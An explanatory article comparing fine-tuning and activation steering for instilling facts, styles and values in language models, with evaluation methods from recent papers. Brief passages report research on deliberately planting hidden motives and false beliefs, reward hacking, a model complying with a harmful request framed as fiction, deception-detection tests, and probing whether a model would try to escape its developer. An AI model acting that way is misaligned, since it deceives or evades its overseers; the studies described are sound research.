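# Instilling a concept or behaviour in a language model: training on data compared with activation steering

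## Weights, activations and the concepts put into them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The people who build and study these models often want to instill a particular concept in one, which here means a fact, a habit of style, a value or a fixation on some topic. There are two main ways to do this. One is to train the model on text chosen for the purpose, which changes the numbers stored in the model. The other, activation steering, adds something to the model's intermediate calculations each time it runs, without changing the stored numbers.

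A company offering a public assistant will usually want a change that lasts, while a researcher testing forty concepts in an afternoon would prefer one she can switch off. It is harder to say whether training and steering do the same thing to the model, and even asking that properly requires some vocabulary.

### What happens when a model runs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are usually split into several. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. Software then picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

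Nearly all current language models are transformers, and an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internal workings of neural networks, sets out their architecture in a form that makes steering easy to understand. The model first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps 4096 numbers, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part that goes by the name of MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something from it and adds the result:

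x ← x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

This running sum, one per token, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its output to the sum, a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer reaches the later layers in the same way as an earlier layer's output.

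Most of the computation inside a layer is multiplication by large matrices. For example, a matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns turns an input vector a into an output vector h = Wa. The entries of W are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and every prompt. The entries of a and h are activations, which the model computes again for each token. Training changes h by changing weights such as those in W, while steering leaves the weights alone and adds directly to activations such as h.

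### How training sets the weights

Training uses text in which the next token is already known. At each position, the software computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these changes.

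Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3's stages are unusually easy to study because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for each one. The first stage, pretraining, starts with random weights and is when a model learns grammar and most of its facts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including crawled web text and academic PDFs.

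Midtraining comes next, with another 100 billion tokens that the Olmo team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. (A shorter stage after that prepares the model for long documents.) The model is still predicting the next token, but according to *ReMiT* (2026), the data improve in quality and the learning rate drops from its plateau almost to zero. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, where post-training covers everything that turns the text predictor into an assistant. Midtraining is attractive to anyone with a concept to instil because they can train the model on articles, reports and letters about the concept before the model has any habits as an assistant.

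Demonstration fine-tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning, gives the model those habits. The data are conversations, each with a request and a reply of the wanted kind. The loss is the same −log p as before, so the model learns to continue a request with that sort of reply. The Olmo team follows this with preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the replies that scored well.

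Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It needs a lot of memory, partly because the software has to keep running averages for each weight that it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to reduce this. It freezes W and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B has 4096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. The experimenter chooses the rank, which is 8 here. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trained numbers as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. In this example that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 of the 4096 × 4096, or about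 16.8 million, numbers in the whole matrix.

The saving comes with a limit on how the output can change. For any input vector, the change that BA makes to the output is a mixture of the same eight directions, the columns of B. This seems not to matter for many purposes. Hu and colleagues (2021) reported in *LoRA* that the method could cut the number of trained weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000, and that it did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the four models they tested. But they were adapting models to particular tasks, and whether a few directions per matrix are enough for a new fact or a new value is a separate question.

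### Steering and prompting

Activation steering adds a vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream while the model runs, so setting α to zero restores the original model. Researchers commonly compute the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average activations on texts with it.

Prompting is the third and most familiar route. A person writes the concept into the input, for instance "Answer in one sentence." This changes the activations through the input, without editing them directly or changing any weights. Prompting takes very little effort, so it is the baseline that training and steering both have to beat. If an instruction produces the same effect, there should be another reason to use training or steering, such as making the effect persist when a user asks for the opposite, or studying the model's internals.

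In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe a model's weights as defining a landscape of possible behaviour, with each run tracing a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes where the path starts, and steering deflects the path partway along. This is only a metaphor, but it explains why the methods could produce similar outputs by different means. Ostermann and colleagues also observe that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning.

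### A topic, a fact, a habit and a value

"Instilling a concept" can refer to several quite different tasks. One is instilling a topic, which succeeds when the model's replies focus on that topic. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the company's researchers found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the model processes a mention or a picture of the bridge. When they turned that combination up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

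A fact is something the model should treat as true, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. This claim is a useful test because most recipes use a temperature closer to 350°F, so the new figure has to displace the one the model learned in pretraining.

Brevity is an example of a behaviour or style. To learn it, a model only has to give shorter replies, not learn a fact or understand a principle. The Olmo team wanted its Instruct models to give short, direct answers, so it adjusted the length of the replies in its preference data to favour concise ones. Ettinger and colleagues report that the brevity persisted through later reinforcement learning.

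Values are the hardest of these to identify, because we see them in choices, mostly those where acting on a value means giving something up. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading voyages in which an AI dispatcher can follow a charter of fair allocation or maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crews.

Success at one of these jobs does not imply success at another. Making a model keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge does not give it new information about the bridge. A model might answer a direct question about oven temperature with 450°F and still put 350°F in a recipe. In the trading world, one model learned the charter's criteria as facts without adopting them as values. It could recite them about as well as a model that followed them, but it followed the charter in only 13% of the cases where the charter conflicted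 with profit.

Different values can also produce the same behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, consider a set of chat transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and expresses other similar preferences. The transcripts are consistent with a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no broader value behind the specific preferences. Even if a model reproduced every transcript perfectly, we couldn't tell from the transcripts which of these it had acquired.

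### Why people do it

The commercial motive is to shape assistants. Some developers write a document describing how a model should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, and then train the model towards it. They cannot demonstrate the right behaviour in every situation a deployed model will meet, as Baines and colleagues point out, so they look for something to instil that will carry over to the rest. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) sought to give Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, principles that would guide its behaviour even in circumstances far from its training. Instilled behaviour does not always carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents,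 but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and as an agent.

Researchers also give models odd traits on purpose, to test their methods for examining models. A method for detecting hidden motives, for example, is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what motives, if any, it has. It is much easier to check on a model that a colleague has given a particular motive. Invented content helps, because a model can hardly have learned it from anything but the researchers' text. Baines and colleagues taught some of their models a fictional "Python 4", a programming language in which every line ends with a double semicolon and there is a third truth value, Perhaps, besides True and False.

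Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog asked whether training a model on documents that discuss a behaviour makes the model more likely to engage in it. Their example was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The prompts in such a test do not mention the documents' content, so any effect must come through the weights.

### Criteria for comparing the methods

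With motives this varied, no single method is probably best for everything. Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging ways to adapt a model and rate the main methods on each. In the table below, a plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means they systematically report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, thin or heavily dependent on the task. The steering column covers vectors built by subtraction, as described above.

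| Criterion | Question | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the effect stable across repeated trials and similar inputs? | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | Does it carry over to settings absent from training? | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | Does it leave unrelated behaviour alone? | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | Is it cheap to set up and run? | + | − | + | + |
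| Data efficiency | Does it work with little data? | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | Do several changes combine without interfering? | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can one undo it without lasting side effects? | + | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues gave these ratings to other people's papers without running any experiments, and they describe the ratings as "indicative rather than definitive". They also warn that methods with the same rating may differ a good deal in accuracy.

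Some of the entries are better supported than others. The reversibility ratings mostly follow from how the methods work, since removing the steering vector or the LoRA addition leaves the original weights intact. The minus for full fine-tuning is a little harsh, because restoring a saved copy of the old weights reverses it too. The plus for LoRA's composability fits poorly with the paper's own text, which calls it challenging to combine several LoRA modules cleanly. The case for full fine-tuning on generalisation is that any modern model generalises after post-training, but that is weak evidence that a newly instilled fact or value will generalise as it should.

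Steering's clearest advantage over training is supposed to be its specificity. Part of the evidence is that steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by only 2–4%. Such an exam can detect lost knowledge, but it would miss a model that brings up a concept where it is irrelevant, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in a letter about tax.

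## Tests of whether a concept has been instilled

A test has to suit the kind of concept being instilled. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a letter about tax is a success if the aim was to make the model obsessed with the bridge, but a fault if the aim was to teach it a fact about the bridge. Most of the tests below use only the model's output, so researchers can run them on trained, steered and prompted models.

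### Scoring the model's replies

One obvious approach is to check whether the concept appears in the output and whether the output is still any good. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing methods, around this idea. For each of 500 concepts, they gave the altered model ten instructions from a general collection and let it write up to 128 tokens in response to each. An LLM judge, which is a second language model that does the marking, then gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score (c) measures how well the reply includes the concept, the relevance score (r) whether it relates to the instruction, and the fluency score (f) whether it reads naturally. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

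score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A reply with 2, 0 and 2 gets 0, because any zero makes the harmonic mean zero. The ordinary averages would be 1.67 and 1.33, so a fluent reply that ignored the question would score only slightly lower than one that half answered it. Since the judge gives whole numbers, the overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a method that averages less than 1 must have produced some replies that scored 0.

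When Wu and colleagues asked the judge for a single rating, it usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They needed the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well by producing disjointed words related to both the concept and the instruction. They also had the judge write an explanation before each score, which worked much better than asking for the score alone.

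The scores still leave out a lot, including how informative a reply is, which the marking instructions tell the judge to disregard. In one example, a model steered towards the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences was asked to explain natural selection. It wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. The judge gave the reply 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or 1.2 overall, and took off no marks for the nonsense about biology.

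This test suits topics and styles much better than facts. A model that has properly learned that cakes bake at 450°F should not mention it when explaining natural selection, but the model would score zero for leaving it out.

A test that uses a language model as judge also depends on the judge recognising the concept. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, towards "evil" and had the larger Gemma 3 12B label each reply as evil or not. They deliberately told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. As they increased the steering strength, the share of "evil" replies rose, dipped and then rose again. When they read the replies, they found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Stricter instructions,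 with examples of sadness and gloom that should not count, greatly reduced this false rise.

An error like this could lead an experimenter to choose a steering strength that produces gloom instead of evil. Switching judges might not help. Taimeskhanov and colleagues got similar curves from three judges, all models trained to follow instructions, but judges can agree because they make the same mistake. The team also doubts that a continuous score from 0 to 1 would solve the problem, since loosely related words could still earn partial credit. *AxBench* has a different potential bias because GPT-4o mini both wrote the training examples for each concept and judged the results. A model fine-tuned on those examples may score higher just because it writes like the judge.

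### Asking about a fact

With a fact, we want to know whether the model treats the claim like things it learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the degree to which it does "belief depth". "Belief" here means a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, and does not assume that the model has a mind. The researchers devised a set of tests for belief depth and applied them to 24 false claims, including the one about cakes. They focused mainly on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on articles, textbooks and other texts that another model has written as if a claim were true.

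Direct questions come in several forms. A multiple-choice question has one answer that fits the false claim and another that fits the truth. For an open-ended question, the model answers in its own words, and a judge (here Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model) decides whether the answer better fits the false claim or the truth. In context comparison, which is harder to pass, the model reads two long descriptions, one of the real world and one of a world where the claim is true, and says which is more likely to be accurate.

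Direct questions, including multiple-choice ones, are quick to run, but a model can answer them by repeating its training text. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single text instead of varied documents, scores on direct questions barely changed, but scores on tests of wider use were much lower. Multiple choice also shows the model the false answer, and with two options, a model that guesses will pick it half the time.

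Tests of generality look for the claim in work that depends on it. Slocum and colleagues use three kinds:

- A downstream task is a practical job, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- A causal implication is a consequence of the claim. For the cake claim, they ask about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning how hot the ovens should be.
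- A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of a quantity that would be different if the claim were true. A bakery's budget for maintaining equipment is one example, because the temperature of an oven affects how long it lasts.

The judge again decides which version of the fact the answer fits better. This gets harder as the question becomes less directly related to the claim. A maintenance budget also depends on the number of ovens and the cost of repairs, so a high figure may have nothing to do with the baking temperature. Prompted models also do well on these tests. Passing shows that a model uses the claim, but not that it would keep using it if somebody objected.

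Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that fit neither the false claim nor the truth. Suppose that of 100 answers, 40 fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear answers gives a belief rate of 80%, and counting them gives 40%. This matters most when the models being compared avoid the question at different rates. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model refused to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model. Slocum and colleagues disclose this and say that their scores cover only the answers the models did give. Reporting all three shares would take no extra work and would let readers see how much the result depends on leaving out the unclear answers.

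### Arguing with the model

Robustness tests check whether the model sticks to the claim when challenged. The first adds a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. The second gives the model a passage that assumes the claim and asks what is false in it. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet debates the model over four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to talk it out of the claim.

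The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. Averaging the test results would hide this difference. The passage test may also be unusually revealing, because asking for criticism implies that there is an error to find.

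A model could also keep defending an implanted claim in a debate because it rarely reconsiders anything. In a related experiment, the team had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think at length about implanted claims. It switched sides in at most 10% of cases, whether from false to true or from true to false. The team suggests that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to question what they already believe. A useful control would be to argue against a true fact in the same way and see whether the model defends it more firmly.

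The wording of the first test would be false for a steered model, which has not recently been fine-tuned. More neutral wording, such as a warning that something may have distorted the model's answers, would be fairer to both methods.

### Looking for unwanted changes

A model that gives 450°F as the oven temperature for cakes might start giving it for bread as well. Specificity tests check for this spillover, for instance with questions about control facts, which are related facts that should not have changed.

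Researchers also look for leakage, where the concept turns up in answers to unrelated prompts. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with a false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous backing from US regulators. They used three sets of questions. The first was close to the topic, such as how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. The second was more distant, such as how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The third was unrelated but contained bait, because completely bland questions might never trigger leakage. In one prompt, a user wants help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson and asks how to make committee votes moving. One trained model worked Relyvrio's trial results into the novel. The researchers counted every mention of the drug, accurate or not, and compared the rate with the original model's.

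Another test is to ask the model whether it has any surprising beliefs. Trained models often answered with the implanted claim, probably because the training documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. A model that had encountered the claim in normal pretraining would probably not associate it with surprise.

Researchers test general ability with exams such as MMLU or by measuring cross-entropy, the average −log p loss on ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculate it on a million tokens from the web. Because this average covers many topics, it can stay almost unchanged when the damage is confined to one of them, such as baking.

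### Reading the activations

A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of a model's activation vector and a learned vector, then converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. To test whether the model believes an implanted claim, the experimenter trains the probe on uncontroversial statements and then applies it to the claim.

Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

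They also devised a stricter test, which looks for any direction in the activations that identifies the implanted false claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each topic. Including implanted true claims prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising signs of synthetic training text. If the probe cannot detect a false claim, the claim looks like real knowledge, at least to a linear classifier.

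Neither version is conclusive about what the model believes. Prompted models do well on the first but then often drop the claim under pressure. A model can fail the second for reasons unrelated to disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the strict probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, so a claim could fail the probe because it is unusual, even if the model treats it as true.

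Steering adds a difficulty of its own. If the experimenter adds αv to the activations at the layer that the probe reads, the probe's output becomes

w · (x + αv) = w · x + α(w · v)

Adding a steering vector αv to a layer's activations shifts the reading of a linear probe with weights w at that layer by α(w · v), whatever the model goes on to write. If v points even slightly along w, a large enough α will make the probe register a change that is just the experimenter's own addition. Probing a later layer helps, but a behavioural test is still necessary because a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for producing it. In *AxBench*, vectors taken from linear probes were among the best for detection but among the worst for steering.

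### Conflicting values and later training

To identify a model's value, researchers need choices in which two candidate values would lead to different actions. In the trading world of Baines and colleagues, these are the voyages for which the best crew under the charter is not the cheapest. If a model has learned to prefer cream cheese to Brie, researchers can offer it an expensive American product and a cheap foreign one to test whether it prefers American products or cheap ones.

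The score is the share of conflict cases in which the model acts on each value. It makes sense to ask the model to state the value as well, because a model that never learned the charter will make similar choices to one that knows it but ignores it. The cases can also mislead if their options differ in an irrelevant way. If the fair crew always came first in the list, a habit of picking the first option would look like fairness. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the order and include cases where the values agree.

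To test whether a concept persists, researchers can train the model further on something else and then repeat the earlier tests. Wu and colleagues list continued training among the ways to get round behaviour instilled by fine-tuning or prompting. The result probably depends on the later training, so one success, such as the Olmo models' lasting brevity, does not guarantee another. Some forgetting might also be general, so the natural comparison is with how well the model retains a similarly obscure fact from pretraining.

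Further training cannot erase a steering vector, but it does change the activations to which the experimenter adds it, so the test is whether the old vector still works on the updated model.

### What a fair comparison needs

A score means little without the untouched model's score on the same test. Some of Slocum and colleagues' false claims deny surprising events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The untouched model already found these claims quite plausible, so a high score after training would be very little evidence that the training had instilled them.

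The comparison also needs a model given a good prompt, since a method that outperforms a single flat sentence in the system prompt may not outperform a better prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt from each concept's description.

The test material should also differ from the training material, because otherwise a model could do well by repeating the sort of text it was trained on. For this reason, the strict probe has to work on a topic absent from its training data, and it is informative to ask a model trained on articles about baking to write software.

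Chance also affects the results, because the order of the training data and the starting values of a LoRA addition are usually random. A different random seed (the number that fixes these choices) gives a somewhat different model. Wu and colleagues averaged over three seeds when they measured how much data their steering method needs. In one experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built the steering vector five times from fresh samples of text. The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' main comparisons show the spread across different claims. This helps readers judge whether a result holds for more than cakes, but not whether a second training run on the same claim would give the same result.

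A test of steering needs separate instructions for choosing the strength and for scoring it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept, chose the best using five of the ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Using the same five for both would have inflated the result, since the highest of 14 noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Five instructions are not many for making the choice, but choosing a strength for each concept favours steering, because the fine-tuned and prompted models get a single attempt with nothing to adjust.

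### Belief and role-play

Language models readily play parts, and one that is playing along with a false claim will give many of the same answers as one that believes it. One replication of the early work on synthetic documents used Llama 3.3 70B and a false claim about honey spoiling. When a system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true, the model scored 100% on all four measures of belief, higher than the fine-tuned model. It stayed at or close to 100% when further system prompts challenged the claim. A model told to pretend presumably doesn't believe what it says, so full marks on those measures don't prove belief.

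Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check. A model instructed to pretend also did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but it did badly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The fine-tuned model mostly held up under that instruction, so they conclude that it was not simply pretending, which answers part of the objection. The two experiments gave different results on whether a pretence survives a challenge, perhaps because of the wording. An instruction to pretend conflicts with an instruction to say what you really believe, and the score may mostly reflect which of the two the model follows.

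The result of a training experiment by the same team is harder to explain away. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim was true. When they tested the model without that prompt, it no longer asserted the claim. At least in that experiment, the model learned to act out the claim without learning the claim itself.

Another test is to raise the stakes, since a model that is only playing along ought to stop when somebody is about to get hurt. The honey replication tried this with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions from people who clearly planned to drink it undiluted. The results did not separate believers from pretenders as expected. A commenter pointed out that the fine-tuned model had also scored very low on ordinary open questions, so it may never have learned the claim properly. They suggested starting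 with a false claim that is harmless in itself and becomes dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a model trained to believe that uranium is lighter than air could be asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Even a well-designed version of this test would assume that a model stops role-playing when a request is harmful, which is not always true. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request in a scenario explicitly labelled as fiction, and its reasoning included a statement that the scenario was fictional.

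In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that testing a lie detector for models requires examples of lies, and that labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. They examined MASK, a collection of scenarios for measuring honesty. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it took the scenario for a writing exercise.

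Smith and colleagues used a simple follow-up test, telling the model, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After the MASK scenarios, this almost always made Gemini return to its own identity. But when a system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They thought it more likely that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself than that Gemini was just following its system prompt.

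Smith and colleagues think that fine-tuned models raise much the same difficulty as ordinary ones, and that in the worst case there may be no definite answer to what a current model believes. If they are right, it is a mistake to assume that prompting always produces pretence and training always produces belief.

Whether a model is sincere hardly matters for many purposes, such as getting an assistant to give shorter replies. It matters a great deal to a researcher who makes a model believe it has a chance to escape from its developer's computers, to see whether it would try. If the model takes the situation for a story, its escape attempt may only show how it expects the story to continue.

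## Mathematical comparisons of steering and weight changes

Some differences between steering and training follow from arithmetic alone. For example, a steering vector is normally the same for every prompt, while a change to a weight matrix affects some inputs more than others. In one case, steering and changing a weight are exactly the same operation. In other cases, how similar they are depends on how the experimenter built the vector and on the size of the change.

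### Building a steering vector

The usual method, subtracting one set of average activations from another, goes by the name of difference in means. For a concept such as "evil", Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 12B to show the trait and sampled 500 responses of 300 tokens each. For the texts without the concept, they either asked for the opposite trait or sampled 500 texts from an empty prompt. They then ran the model they wanted to steer on every text, recorded the residual stream at one layer and averaged it over the tokens, which gave one vector x per text. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

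v = (mean x with the concept) − (mean x without it)

The software then adds αv at the same layer, usually at every token:

x ← x + αv

If the activations had only two dimensions, and their averages were (3, 2) with the concept and (1, 2) without it, v would be (2, 0). The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts have in common and keeps what differs, which may be more than the concept. For instance, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the texts with the concept, but took the texts without it from the model they planned to steer. Their vector may therefore contain some of the difference between the two models' prose.

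The experimenter also has to choose a layer. Many studies use one or two layers for every concept, often near the middle of the model. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best layer varies by concept. For each concept, they computed 500 differences in activations, from 5 pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, and measured how closely the differences agreed in direction at each layer. Steering was more likely to work at layers with high agreement, so the choice can be narrowed before steering anything. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly tries to predict a vector's reliability from how well the two sets of activations separate.

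### Vectors that come from training

An experimenter can also find v by gradient descent. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the model's weights stay frozen while the software adds v at every token and adjusts it to lower the loss on replies that contain the concept:

loss = −Σ log p(next token, with v added)

Demonstration fine-tuning uses the same loss, but here the optimizer adjusts only the entries of v. There are 4096 of them in a model with 4096-dimensional activations.

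Rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It trains one vector w both to detect the concept and to produce it. At each token, the detection score is x · w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the software averages the k highest scores in the text, calls the average s, and steers with

x ← x + sw

The loss is the one above plus a penalty on the scores outside the top k, which encourages w to respond to only a few tokens. After training, Wu and colleagues drop s and add αw, choosing α as they would for any other vector.

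A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not need texts with labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of features, out of a collection of many thousands. Each feature has one vector for reading the activations and another for writing to them:

f = φ(x · w_read + c)

x ← x + αw_write

Here f measures how active the feature is, c is a learned constant, and the function φ sets low values to zero. The experimenter looks for a feature whose label matches the concept and uses w_write as the steering vector.

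Anthropic's researchers used a variant of steering called clamping on Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping forces f to a chosen value t, which amounts to adding (t − f)w_write, so the size of the change depends on the input. If t is 10, clamping adds 10w_write when the feature is inactive but only 2w_write when f is already 8.

### When steering equals a weight change

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning and steering as changes to a single formula. Many parts of a transformer compute Wx + c, where x is the input, W is a weight matrix, and c, the bias, is a vector of weights that stays the same for every input. The table shows what each method adds to the output and how many numbers it needs when W is 4096 × 4096.

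| Method | Change in the output | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning W and c | (ΔW)x + Δc | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | B(Ax) | 65,536 |
| Steering | αv | 4,096 |

Steering with a constant vector αv is exactly equivalent to changing a bias from c to c + αv, whatever the size of the vector. The last matrix in an MLP writes to the residual stream, so adding αv to that matrix's bias has the same effect as adding αv to the stream after the MLP. If the matrix has no bias, an experimenter can add a bias equal to αv. The result can be saved as an ordinary model, which others can run without steering software.

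Steering is equivalent to changing a bias only if the software adds the same vector at every token. The two are not equivalent if it steers only the last token, clamps a feature or adjusts α to the prompt.

Most weight changes, on the other hand, are not equivalent to a constant vector. The simplest change to W has rank 1, and consists of a vector a that reads the input and a vector b that the layer adds to its output. The change in the output is

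b(a · x)

If a = (1, 0), the weight change adds b for the input (1, 0), because a · x = 1, and nothing for (0, 1), because a · x = 0. It adds half of b for (0.5, 0.5) and −b for (−1, 0). Steering with b would add b in all four cases. A LoRA addition of rank 8 is a sum of eight such terms, each with its own a and b, so it can respond to eight different properties of the input.

If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common, the constant vector that best approximates this rank-1 change by squared error is the average, b/2. This is half the correct change for the first input, while the second should not change at all. The approximation improves when a · x is nearly the same for all the model's inputs. This could happen in practice, since activation vectors may share a large component, and it would help explain any success in turning trained adapters into steering vectors.

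This matters for which concepts suit steering. A preference for short replies should apply nearly everywhere, so adding a constant vector seems reasonable. A false claim about baking temperatures should affect text about cakes but not a letter about tax. That seems closer to an input-dependent change such as b(a · x), where a · x is large when the text is about cakes.

The later layers are not linear, which weakens this argument. Suppose a later part of the model computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Adding 0.6 to x leaves the output at 0 when x = 0, but raises it from 0 to 0.1 when x = 0.5. A constant vector can therefore affect the final reply to some prompts and hardly affect others. But this selectivity depends on what the later layers already compute, whereas training can adjust a itself.

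### Imitating fine-tuning inside an MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how closely steering can reproduce fine-tuning if the added vector may depend on the input. They begin with the gated MLP in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It has three weight matrices:

MLP(x) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W_g and W_u each multiply the input. The nonlinear function φ turns the output of W_g into a gate, which scales each entry of the output of W_u. W_d then maps the result back to the size of the residual stream.

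Adila and colleagues compare a small change to x with small changes to the three matrices, using a first-order expansion. This keeps the terms proportional to the change and drops the smaller terms that involve its square. For example, 1.01² is 1.0201, and the first-order estimate is 1.02. Writing g for W_g x and u for W_u x, a change Δx before the MLP alters the output by about

W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δx) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δx)]

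where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning alters it by about

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g x) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u x)]

The expressions in brackets have the same form, with W_g Δx in place of ΔW_g x and W_u Δx in place of ΔW_u x. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the steering formula because it comes from changing the last matrix, which takes effect after the gate. Steering before the MLP can only act through the gate. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering after the MLP can account for updates that steering before it cannot.

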